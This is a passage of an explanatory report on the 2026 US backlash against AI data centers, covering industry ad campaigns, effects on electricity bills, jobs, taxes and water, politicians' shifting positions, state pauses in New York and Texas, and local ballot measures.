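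More than two dozen North Carolina counties and cities had passed moratoriums by then. Levi said the industry wanted to explain what data centers do and how they use water and energy. Mary Maclean Asbill, who directs the Southern Environmental Law Center's work in the state, wanted proof of the promised jobs instead of "some fanciful tale told on a television ad."

Moore found that the groups' ads had nearly 54 million YouTube views across five states by early September. The number of people who saw them is lower, because the same person can see an ad many times. Some of the ads claimed that data centers across the nation "are paying their own energy costs," which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disputes.

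### Meta's small towns

Meta spent $6.4 million in the last few months of 2025 on ads under its own name about its data centers in Altoona, Iowa, and Los Lunas, New Mexico, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Bonifield's *Meta data centers ad campaign*. In the Altoona ad, the town is close to disappearing until Meta arrives, and the data center allows people to keep meeting at the diner and going to football games.

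The ads ran in cities from Sacramento to Washington, which were poor places to reach people in small towns with a data center proposal. Futurism's *Chip's Challenge* reported that marketing analysts told the Times Meta was probably trying to influence lawmakers as well as residents. The locations support this, since Sacramento is California's capital.

Common Dreams quoted a report that Meta had spent at least $5 million in one month of 2025 on television ads about its pledge to invest $600 billion in technology infrastructure. That spending probably overlaps with the $6.4 million, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

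The industry was already worried about the midterms by then. E&E News' *Data centers have a political problem* reported that candidates had just won elections by campaigning against new data centers. A new AI trade group was giving members of Congress talking points and arranging visits to data centers, and the Data Center Coalition had nearly tripled its lobbying spending from one quarter to the next.

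### New campaigns in October 2026

Companies with a stake in particular projects also bought ads. In mid-October, the developers of Project Lighthouse, a $15 billion campus under construction in Wisconsin, were advertising widely across the southeast of the state (Gaul, 2026, *Residents weigh benefits and concerns as Project Lighthouse data center ads hit*). Wisconsin was one of the three states where Build American AI had started its campaign, so people there could have seen ads for data centers from both the developers and Build American AI.

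At about the same time, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. Its first job was to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*. Joining the group doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement in June that it gave nothing to super PACs, but it put the company openly on the same side as Build American AI in the fight over data centers.

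| Campaign | Who was behind it | Where and when | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | Leading the Future's network; donors mostly undisclosed | Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, from August 31, 2026 | "Millions" planned; total spent unknown |
| Building the Future | Build American AI | From mid-October 2026 | $2.51 million in ads |
| America Connects | Data Center Coalition | Eight states, since 2024 | $367,272 in about a month in North Carolina; nearly 54 million YouTube views in five states |
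| Meta | Meta | Cities from Sacramento to Washington, late 2025 | $6.4 million |
| Project Lighthouse | The site's developers | Southeastern Wisconsin, October 2026 | Unknown |

Of these campaigns, only Meta's ended early enough to compare with later polls. In Politico's polls, opposition to a data center close to home rose by 13 points between January 2026, just after the ads ended, and July. Opposition might have risen even faster without the ads, and $6.4 million is not much for a national campaign. But Build American AI was starting from a worse position than Meta had, with nine weeks until the election.

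## Are the campaign's claims about bills, jobs, taxes and water right?

Around the time Build American AI started its campaign, the fund manager Gavin Baker published a defense of data centers on X. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and other technology leaders helped spread it. According to Axios's summary, Baker argued that special electricity rates can make data centers pay for the power plants and grid capacity they need. He also said that construction was creating work for electricians, plumbers and welders, that data centers' property taxes can outweigh their tax breaks, and that newer cooling systems use much less fresh water.

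Baker's statement about what the new rates could do was more careful than the Data Center Coalition's claim that data centers already pay their own energy costs.

### How a data center reaches a household's bill

A household's electricity bill has two main parts, supply (the electricity itself) and delivery (getting it to the home). Data centers are raising both in Illinois, according to Sherman (2026), in *Data centers and your electric bills*, a guide from the state's Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group. The costs arrive in several ways:

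1. **Energy.** The grid operator accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough electricity for that hour. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. A new data center adds demand, so the operator has to use more expensive plants.
2. **Capacity.** Some grid operators also pay plants to be available when demand peaks in a future year. They set this price by auction, using forecasts, so a data center can raise it before opening.
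3. **Lines.** The utility builds power lines and substations. State or federal regulators let it recover the cost, plus a profit, from customers over many years.
4. **Sharing.** Regulators divide these costs among households, businesses and large users. If the utility sells more electricity, it can spread its fixed costs more thinly.

In some states, the utility owns its power plants and recovers their cost through rates, much as it does for power lines. In others, it buys power on a wholesale market and passes the price on to customers.

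The capacity charge has caused the most trouble on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 states, including Ohio. The charge there rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. According to PJM's independent market monitor, existing and forecast data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the grid's wholesale price from January through July 2026, or 9 percent of the total (Utility Dive, 2026).

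That is about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, close to the national average, would pay about $105 more a year if its supplier passed on the full amount. The average US household price was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), so the increase would be nearly 6 percent of a typical bill. The monitor's figure covers only capacity, so it leaves out any effect data centers had on energy prices or power line costs, and any savings from spreading fixed costs.

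Data centers caused only part of PJM's price increase. In a July presentation, PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), reported that the total wholesale price had risen 50 percent in a year. Its breakdown implies that energy accounted for about three-fifths of the rise and capacity for a third. The monitor attributed only part of the higher capacity costs to data centers.

Much of the capacity charge is for data centers that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion in costs from PJM's December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Some may never open, because companies apply to connect the same project in several places without intending to build them all, as Kay, Kilian and Taylor explain in *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, an analysis for the Federal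 Reserve Bank of Dallas.

PJM's capacity auctions cover a whole region, so a town that blocks a data center may avoid the noise but will still pay the higher capacity price if the developer builds elsewhere in PJM.

### A worked example

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has $600 million in annual fixed costs, so it has to charge 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data center company then asks for another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which is a constant load of about 114 megawatts.

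| What happens | Fixed costs left for ordinary rates | Sales at ordinary rates | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Yearly change for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $600 million | 10 billion | 6.00 cents | None |
| The utility needs $30 million a year of new equipment | $630 million | 11 billion | 5.73 cents | $27 less |
| It needs $120 million a year of new equipment | $720 million | 11 billion | 6.55 cents | $55 more |
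| It builds the $120 million version, but the data center closes | $720 million | 10 billion | 7.20 cents | $120 more |
| A special rate makes the data center pay the $120 million, plus $20 million toward existing costs | $580 million | 10 billion | 5.80 cents | $20 less |

The break-even point is $60 million a year in added fixed costs. Below that, the data center adds less than 6 cents for each kilowatt-hour it buys, and everyone else's rates can fall. This is the industry's best argument about bills, and it is sound as long as the grid has room or the utility can expand it cheaply. The example leaves out energy and capacity prices, which could still rise in any of these cases.

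Rates may not fall even when they should. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures when they ask regulators for new rates. In the second row of the table, a utility that did this would divide $630 million by 10 billion kilowatt-hours and charge 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5.73.

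### What a special rate can and can't do

Baker's argument depends on large-load tariffs, which are separate rates and contract terms for very large electricity users. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 38 new ones since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Its authors work for the consulting firm E3, and the Data Center Coalition paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

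Depending on the tariff, a data center may have to sign a contract for more than ten years, contribute to construction costs, or make a minimum payment each month even if it uses little power. Some tariffs also charge a fee for leaving early. Minimum payments and exit fees protect other customers if the data center closes, as in the fourth row of the table.

A tariff can make a data center pay for its own substation, but it doesn't stop the data center's demand from raising the regional energy and capacity prices that everyone pays. Only enough new supply, or less use of the grid at peak times, can prevent that increase. Some data centers are building power plants that supply them directly, but others will draw on the grid, Axios reported in *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026).

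According to *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, by the environmental group NRDC, PJM expected 5 to 7 gigawatts of new data centers a year from 2027 through 2032 but only 2 to 3 gigawatts of new supply. If that forecast is right, good tariffs alone won't keep bills down. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), New Jersey's government also called data centers the main reason PJM might run short of power.

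The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge says signatories must build, bring or buy new power for their data centers, pay for all the grid upgrades they require, and negotiate separate rates, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*. Seven large technology companies signed in March 2026. It is still a pledge, and households will benefit only if companies deliver the power in time and regulators write the payments into rates.

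Utilities can also give data centers favorable terms in secret contracts. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) identified these contracts as one way for costs to end up on other customers' bills. If the terms are confidential, the public can't check whether a data center is paying its share.

### Do data centers pay their own energy costs?

The Union of Concerned Scientists bases its objection to the ads on evidence about power lines. Its analyst Mike Jacobs reviewed utilities' 2024 filings in seven PJM states and found 130 projects to connect data centers directly to high-voltage lines. For more than 95 percent of the projects, local customers were charged the entire cost of the connection, for a total of $4.3 billion, according to *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs*. In Illinois, the cost was $239 million.

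Jacobs (2025), in *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts*, blames higher bills on the outdated practice of sharing connection costs among customers. This made little difference when a connection served an ordinary customer, but data centers need far more power. Local lines for data centers also fall into what he calls a "regulatory gap," Utility Dive reported, and he wants regulators to charge the cost of these lines to the customer who needs them.

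Jacobs made a broader objection to Moore, saying that in most of the cases that had come before regulators, data centers were "distinctly not" paying to build new power plants.

The $4.3 billion is a gross cost. Data centers pay for transmission through their rates, which will return some of the money over the years, so households' net loss will be smaller and could be zero. The projects also predate most of the new tariffs. But the ads said data centers were paying their own costs "across the nation," and the filings contradict that.

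Beer and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion because they asked instead whether data centers' total payments cover the cost of serving them. They found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. E3's earlier work for Virginia's legislative auditor found no sign of such a subsidy in that state, the world's largest data center market. Another E3 study found that Amazon's data centers in four utility areas brought in an average of $3.4 million more per site than they cost to serve. Beer and colleagues also say that few studies exist and that the risk of shifting costs to other customers is real.

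### Have rates gone up or down?

Two studies of overlapping periods disagree about whether data centers raised or lowered household electric rates. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers built from 2019 to 2024 lowered average household rates by about 6 percent. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised household rates by 2.1 percent.

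Comparing states can't show how data centers affect electricity prices, because developers may choose places where power is cheap. Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a 1947 highway plan. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along the interstates, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers for a reason unrelated to today's electricity prices. Two of the researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which has close ties to utilities.

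The method works only if highways affect prices solely through data centers, after accounting for population and economic output. That assumption could fail if, for example, states with a lot of highway also have more room for cheap wind and solar power. The result held when the researchers controlled for the types of power plant each state added. The statistical link between highways and data centers was fairly weak, though the researchers used a test designed for that problem.

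Meeks and colleagues linked the arrival of data centers to the prices and investments of individual utilities. Prices for all customers rose by an average of 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, and by more in states with competitive power markets. They rose less where data centers led to better use of the existing grid. The smaller increase there fits Watten and colleagues' explanation for falling rates, although the two studies' overall results differ.

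*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) simulated the power market hour by hour and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price, so the national increase implies retail rates about 3.5 percent higher, before any savings from spreading fixed costs over more electricity use. About half of the extra money paid to power plants went to plants that would have run anyway.

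The California data in *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, a study by the National Center for Energy Analytics, don't fully support its title. The study found that new data centers raised the local cost of grid congestion by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour, but it found no effect on the system-wide part of the energy price. It compared prices at different points on the grid, and the system-wide part is the same at every point, so the comparison couldn't have revealed an increase.

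*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) found that new power capacity came to a county three years after its first data center. Electricity prices can rise in the meantime, even if the larger grid eventually spreads its costs over more sales.

Data centers probably had only a modest effect on the average household's electricity rates through 2024, and may have either raised or lowered them. The case that they lower rates is much weaker in PJM since then. Watten and colleagues warn that their result comes from a period of fairly modest construction, and that shortages of turbines and transformers, or demand that never materializes, could reverse it. A national average can also hide differences in who pays. A study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that lower-income rural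 households bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

### Jobs

The Department of Energy forecasts 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones, a ratio of about five to one, at its Portsmouth site in Ohio, where it is working with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio. The site is exceptional because it would be the largest data center and power complex in the world, with 10 gigawatts of new power generation.

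An ordinary data center employs far fewer people. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a report critical of them, says one can operate with only a few dozen employees. Heatmap reported that Virginia requires developers to create just 50 new jobs to qualify for its sales tax exemption.

Counting only the people who work inside a data center understates its effect on the local economy. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found lasting increases in total employment and in the number of businesses where data centers grew. The effect on construction was stronger at first. House prices also rose and stayed higher, which helps homeowners but hurts renters.

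The Department of Energy says the data center industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, a much broader measure than direct employment. A county with its first data center can't expect to share in an industry that large.

Baker's claim about electricians, plumbers and welders is right while the boom lasts. Build American AI's claim that construction workers' jobs "are not temporary" is true for workers who can move to the next site. But in a town with one project, most of the jobs end when the building opens, and some of the workers may have come from elsewhere.

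### Taxes

Baker's example was Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property tax base. A town like that can lower its tax rate or spend more on services. Loudoun County in northern Virginia received more than $875 million in tax revenue from data centers in a single year, according to the Department of Energy. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, tax revenue and economic activity connected with a data center helped pay for teacher bonuses of more than $50,000.

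But states give up revenue through sales tax exemptions, mainly for computer equipment. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, that puts the projected cost of Texas's exemption at close to $3.3 billion. The state's sales tax is 6.25 percent, so a company that buys $1 billion of exempt equipment saves $62.5 million, and it saves again each time it replaces the computers.

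Property tax usually goes to counties, towns and schools, while the state bears most of the cost of a sales tax exemption. So Quincy could be much better off even if taxpayers elsewhere in Washington were worse off. Baker's claim that property taxes can outweigh the exemptions may be true of a county's budget but not the state's.

How much an exemption costs a state also depends on whether the developer would have built there without it. If so, the state lost the full amount of the exempted tax, but it lost nothing if the data center would have gone to another state. Technology companies credit Virginia's exemption for much of the industry's growth there, though they have a strong interest in keeping it.

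Local governments can also waive property taxes. The AI Now Institute describes a community that gave up $29 million in property tax through exemptions for corporations in 2024, while Meta had donated about $2 million to the county's school district over the previous decade. A town considering a data center therefore needs to know what the company will pay after exemptions. A town that relies on data centers for half of its tax base could also lose much of its revenue if they close or their equipment falls in value.

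### Water

The amount of water a data center uses depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water into vapor, so the site constantly needs more water. A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid past the computers. If fans cool that liquid with outside air, the site needs very little new water, but if the loop passes its heat to an evaporative cooling tower, the site can still use a lot. Residents therefore can't tell how much water a data center will use just from knowing that it has a closed-loop system.

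A rough calculation shows why data centers' water use can be a serious problem for a town but a minor one for the country. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat. A 100-megawatt data center that cooled itself entirely this way would evaporate a little over 900,000 gallons a day, enough for about 3,000 homes using 300 gallons each. A small town could struggle to supply that much, especially during a drought.

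Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 20 gigawatts. Even if they had all been cooled entirely by evaporation, they would have used about as much water as 640,000 homes, or half a percent of the country's households. Their actual use on site would have been lower because many have other kinds of cooling. The calculation leaves out the water that power plants use to generate electricity for the data centers.

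Alvarez and colleagues found that water taken for public supply rose and stayed higher where data centers grew. Some of the increase may come from a growing local economy rather than cooling, but it is still a reason to doubt that the industry has already solved its water problem.

Baker is right that better cooling can greatly reduce water use, and he said new projects should be required to use it. Without a requirement, residents depend on what the developer chooses to install. They may not even be able to find out how much water a site uses, which is why Virginia's legislature passed a bill to make data centers publish the figure. Cooling without evaporation also usually takes more electricity, particularly in hot weather, when the grid is under the most strain.

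## What did President Trump and the two parties say about data centers?

Like the industry, President Trump promised communities jobs and tax revenue from data centers. From early 2026, he also said technology companies should pay for the power they use. In mid-January, he wrote that the companies building data centers must "pay their own way," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026). He announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24. WRE News' *Trump Says Tech Companies Pledged to Build Power Plants* quotes him telling Congress that the companies "can build their own power plants as part of their factory."

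Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge on March 4. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they "guarantee" that their data centers won't raise household electricity costs, and they will pay for the infrastructure built for them "whether they use the electricity or not."

The proclamation made the pledge "the national policy of the United States" but included no penalty for breaking it. Officials had been asking for non-binding commitments from the start (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Seeks Vows From Tech Firms to Cover Data Center Costs*, 2026). *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that energy market experts doubted the pledge would protect households from higher bills.

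The administration also made it easier for companies to build their own power plants. In July, the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance exempting plants not connected to the public grid from the Clean Air Act's Acid Rain Program, Axios reported.

### What Trump said from July to October

Trump first criticized governors over data centers. After New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused some permits in July, he called the taxes and jobs from data centers "LIQUID GOLD" and said other states would get them instead (Griffing, 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*). In an interview published on August 7, he said Texas was wrong to pause approvals because data centers "could be bigger than oil" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In the same interview, he said he was "not taking positions."

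On August 19, Trump told cryptocurrency leaders at the White House that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance to get a data center, "I would absolutely want it because the jobs are enormous," and said the taxes were enormous too. Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026), in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*, noted that nobody in a competitive midterm race was using this message. Trump conceded that data centers needed "a little public relations help." A few days later, he told his former lawyer Michael Cohen in an interview that communities that turned down data centers were "making a mistake."

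Trump was much harsher on August 31, when he wrote on Truth Social that the only reason for a community not to want data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor." He said towns that preferred to be "successful and rich," with much lower taxes and plenty of work, should "let Data Reign." He added that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement," ABC News reported.

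Like Trump, Fortune (2026) said data center spending had become one of the largest forces in the economy. But national economic growth doesn't guarantee a particular town lower taxes or many permanent jobs.

His argument about China also fits poorly with his claim in the same post that "there are plenty of other places that want them." If that is true, a town that refuses a data center mostly sends it to another American town. China would benefit only if so many places refused that companies couldn't build enough.

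Local officials had reason to be wary of Trump's advice. Residents in more than a dozen cities and towns were trying to recall officials who had supported data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026).

Axios reported that the post drew "rare frustration and confusion" from Trump's followers, but didn't say how widespread this was. The conservative Washington Examiner judged in *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* that he had gone significantly further than before.

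Vice President JD Vance was gentler the same day, saying that companies should build power plants along with their data centers and put power back into the grid. He thought "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where a data center meant higher utility bills. Polls don't support that figure, since many opponents object to noise, pollution, water use or the loss of land.

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune told a South Dakota television station that data centers should supply their own power and stay out of places where they lacked local support. Trump adopted the first of these positions on October 21, less than two weeks before the election, writing that new and large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and to give or sell any surplus to the community or the grid.

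Trump also suggested that companies pay a "dividend" to the community or its residents. He said data centers that had been "highly unpopular" became extremely popular once there was a financial deal (Quasim, 2026, *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers*). Amazon and Meta had recently pledged to invest at least $1 billion each in communities that host their data centers.

*Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot*, from the left-leaning site Talking Points Memo, describes the post as Trump finally coming around to what other Republicans had wanted for months. His tone had changed since August, but much of the policy was older. He had already written in July that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power," with anything left over going to the state and community. The main new elements were the dividend and the admission that some data centers were very unpopular.

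The "mandate" was stricter than the March pledge, which lets companies buy power as well as generate it. But it was only a social media post, and Trump would have needed a law, a regulation or a new agreement with the companies to make building power plants a binding requirement.

### The Senate committee's warning to AI companies

Before Trump made his "mayor or governor" remark, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, his party's Senate campaign arm, had warned AI companies that it could lose a seat because of data centers. Its memo, dated August 18 in press reports, was titled "Ohio Data Center Risk." The committee wrote that data centers, "more than any other thing in this race," were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck."

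In a memo, the committee told the companies to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one," Axios reported. It warned that the campaign against data centers would otherwise "expand far beyond Ohio." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) describes the one-page memo as a desperate plea for the industry to pay for advertising.

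The committee wanted the companies' help, so it had reason to make the danger look large. Blaming data centers for Senator Jon Husted's troubles also drew attention away from the candidate and his campaign. But some evidence supported the warning. Sherrod Brown, Husted's Democratic opponent, was spending millions on ads about data centers, and AI executives told Axios that their own polls were terrible.

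One Republican operative thought the party should have been paying for the ads itself. Republican groups had raised money from technology companies for months, the operative told Axios in *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), and should "stop trying to shake down these tech companies" and start spending the money. The committee was legally free to spend it, because in June it had won the Supreme Court case that let parties spend without limit in coordination with their candidates.

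Hochul called the memo "tone deaf" and said it wasn't the Senate's role to tell companies how to market their products.

The memo also outlined a position for Republican candidates, which was to allow a data center only if residents approved it in a local vote and the company paid for its own power and water. The committee thought voters might prefer a Republican with this position to a Democrat who wanted to stop construction altogether. Vance took a similar position in August and Thune did in September, though Vance didn't mention local approval. Calling opponents "backwards and poor" made the position harder to defend, because it implied that a community had no good reason to vote no.

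Husted tried to show that he was protecting ratepayers by proposing a bill in the Senate, but Democrats blocked it. The bill would have told state regulators to *consider* making technology companies pay for power and grid upgrades, Talking Points Memo reported, so regulators could still have rejected the idea.

### Candidates who changed their position

Politicians in both parties had praised data centers when the projects brought investment and few people objected. By August, many of them were trying to explain their earlier praise or avoid mentioning it.

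| Politician | Earlier position | Position during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott, Republican governor of Texas | Called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 | Paused grid approvals and wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption |
| Jon Husted, Republican senator from Ohio | Championed data centers as lieutenant governor | Proposed a bill on who pays for their power |
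| Tom Tiffany, Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin | Called data centers "exciting new technology" in January 2026 | Wanted to repeal the state's tax incentive |
| Josh Shapiro, Democratic governor of Pennsylvania | Said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of Amazon's $20 billion investment | Signed an order on August 18 with what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" |
| David Crowley, Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin | Said the state could become an AI and data hub for the whole world | Said no community should have to accept a data center |

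Husted told Spectrum News that his position was "not really a shift," according to MPR News (2026). WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026) found that Brown had also changed his position.

In the Wisconsin race, these attacks had little basis in real differences between the candidates. Tiffany branded his opponent "Data Center David Crowley," but Tiffany had voted in December for the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up construction of data centers and other AI infrastructure. Crowley accused Tiffany of trying to distance himself from his record. Both candidates wanted stricter regulation, and neither supported a moratorium. They disagreed most clearly about the tax incentive, which Crowley had not called to repeal.

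Some Republicans went further in opposing data centers than their party's leaders wanted. In Michigan, House Speaker Mike Johnson campaigned with Representative Tom Barrett and warned that a broad moratorium was "kind of a dangerous prospect." The next day, Barrett began airing an ad in which he said he had "stood up to my own party" by voting against tax money for data centers. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for an open House seat after calling for a federal ban.

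Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, wanted data center companies to cover nearby residents' power bills, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). He proposed this more than two months before Trump suggested a dividend.

Democrats used Trump's statements against Republicans who might have preferred to avoid the subject. After Trump's August 19 remark, Aaron Ford quickly said that Trump and Nevada Governor Joe Lombardo were in "lockstep on data centers." Courier Texas' *Trump’s stance on data centers at odds with most Texans* pointed out that the August 31 post contradicted recent shifts by Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate nominee. James Henson, director of the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, told Bedayn and colleagues that the White House seemed "tone deaf at best" and at worst indifferent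 to its own candidates.

### How far did Democrats want to go?

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, took one of the strongest positions against new data centers. Days before winning his primary in August, he called for state and federal moratoriums on them. Rogers, the Republican nominee, also supported a moratorium, lasting one year.

William Lawrence, a progressive activist running against Barrett, also supported a moratorium. He said the issue had brought together "three-time Trump voters, anti-vaxxers, environmentalists, independents, nonvoters" and others who didn't trust large technology companies. David Jolly, the nominee for governor of Florida, wanted to stop construction until the state had studied the full effects. Amy Acton proposed a "conditional moratorium" in Ohio.

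Other Democrats focused on the terms for data centers. Ford wanted to halt new state tax breaks in Nevada, which he put at $200 million, and audit existing projects to see whether they had delivered what was promised. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who was running against Abbott, and the Senate nominee James Talarico accused their Republican opponents of taking donations from the data center industry while supporting its expansion.

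Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was among the Democrats most enthusiastic about data centers, which was one reason Build American AI held up his state as a model. Unlike Hochul and Shapiro, he could not run again in 2026 because of term limits, so he risked less by supporting an unpopular industry.

Democratic voters were more opposed to data centers than Republican voters, but the candidates' positions followed party lines less closely. Gray's federal ban would have been stricter than El-Sayed's moratoriums, and Abbott, a Republican, stopped more projects than most Democratic governors.

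### What New York and Texas did

Hochul and Abbott both acted without waiting for a new law, but they paused different things.

| | New York legislature's bill | Hochul's order | Abbott's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Passed June 4 | Signed July 14 | Ordered August 3 |
| Data centers covered | New ones with peak demand of 20 megawatts or more | Those able to use 50 megawatts or more | Those seeking approval to connect to the main Texas grid |
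| What stops | New state permits | Some state environmental permits | Approvals to move forward with a grid connection |
| When it ends | After one year | When the state finishes an environmental review | When regulators finish the audit |

**New York.** Hochul's data center moratorium, Executive Order No. 62, lasts until the Department of Public Service submits its final review of data centers' effects on energy, water, air and noise. The law firm Davis Polk's client guide, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), calls the delay indefinite. News reports often describe the order as a one-year moratorium, but the one-year limit is in the legislature's bill.

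Under the order, the state's environmental agency must hold applications for permits it has discretion over. The order doesn't affect local permits or applications that the agency had already judged complete, and it exempts sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. Davis Polk suggested that developers consider whether they could shrink a project to less than 50 megawatts. Splitting a project into smaller buildings on adjoining sites wouldn't avoid the order, because it counts those sites together.

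Trump was therefore wrong to say that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in New York. The order could still delay some projects already under construction. Unlike the legislature's bill, the order does not exempt them, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

In most other ways, the bill is stricter. It would create new electricity and water rates for data centers and add labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). DLA Piper notes that some of the bill's requirements would apply to sites as small as 1 megawatt. Hochul's order instead directs officials to consider ways to make data centers pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool, in case they leave other customers paying for unused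 equipment.

*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that in early December the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk, and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it despite the order.

**Texas.** Abbott first addressed costs, telling regulators on June 10 to make sure residents didn't pay for grid upgrades that data centers needed, according to Texas Scorecard's *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs*. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission, replied on July 17 that the commission had taken some steps but needed new legislation to regulate the industry more fully, the law firm Troutman reported. The legislature's next regular session was not until January 2027.

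The August 3 order went much further. Abbott (2026) told Gleeson and the head of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, to audit every data center in the connection process before approving any more. Requests to connect had reached about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, with about 90 percent coming from data centers. Many of those projects will probably never be built, which is a good reason to check them. Abbott also complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use.

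Each project had to disclose its tax breaks, power and water needs, cooling system, owners, and efforts to limit noise and other harm to neighbors. Regulators had to deny a grid connection to any project that didn't comply. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), Abbott wanted to know how far data centers were "paying their own way." The audit would collect that information but wouldn't by itself make a company pay.

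Hinojosa said the pause "could be for one day" and that nobody believed in it. ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals before Abbott's order, which changed the schedule and added requirements, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. But the order also led ERCOT to stop work on a major study of new power lines, Troutman reported. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

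Abbott said data center companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win communities over. Even so, Build American AI praised his approach.

Abbott had also ordered a pause on environmental permits. Texas regulators resumed reviewing them in mid-November, two weeks after the election, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Projects still needed ERCOT's approval to connect to the grid.

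## How did data centers fare at the polls in November 2026?

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Democrats won control of Congress the same day and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. All three winning candidates for governor had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

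The local measures are better evidence of what people thought about data centers, since voters had many other reasons to choose a Democrat for governor.

### The 41 local measures

Ohio held 21 of the votes and Illinois seven. Maine had four, Kansas three, and California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin one each. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or welcomed them. The 40 results differ a lot in legal force:

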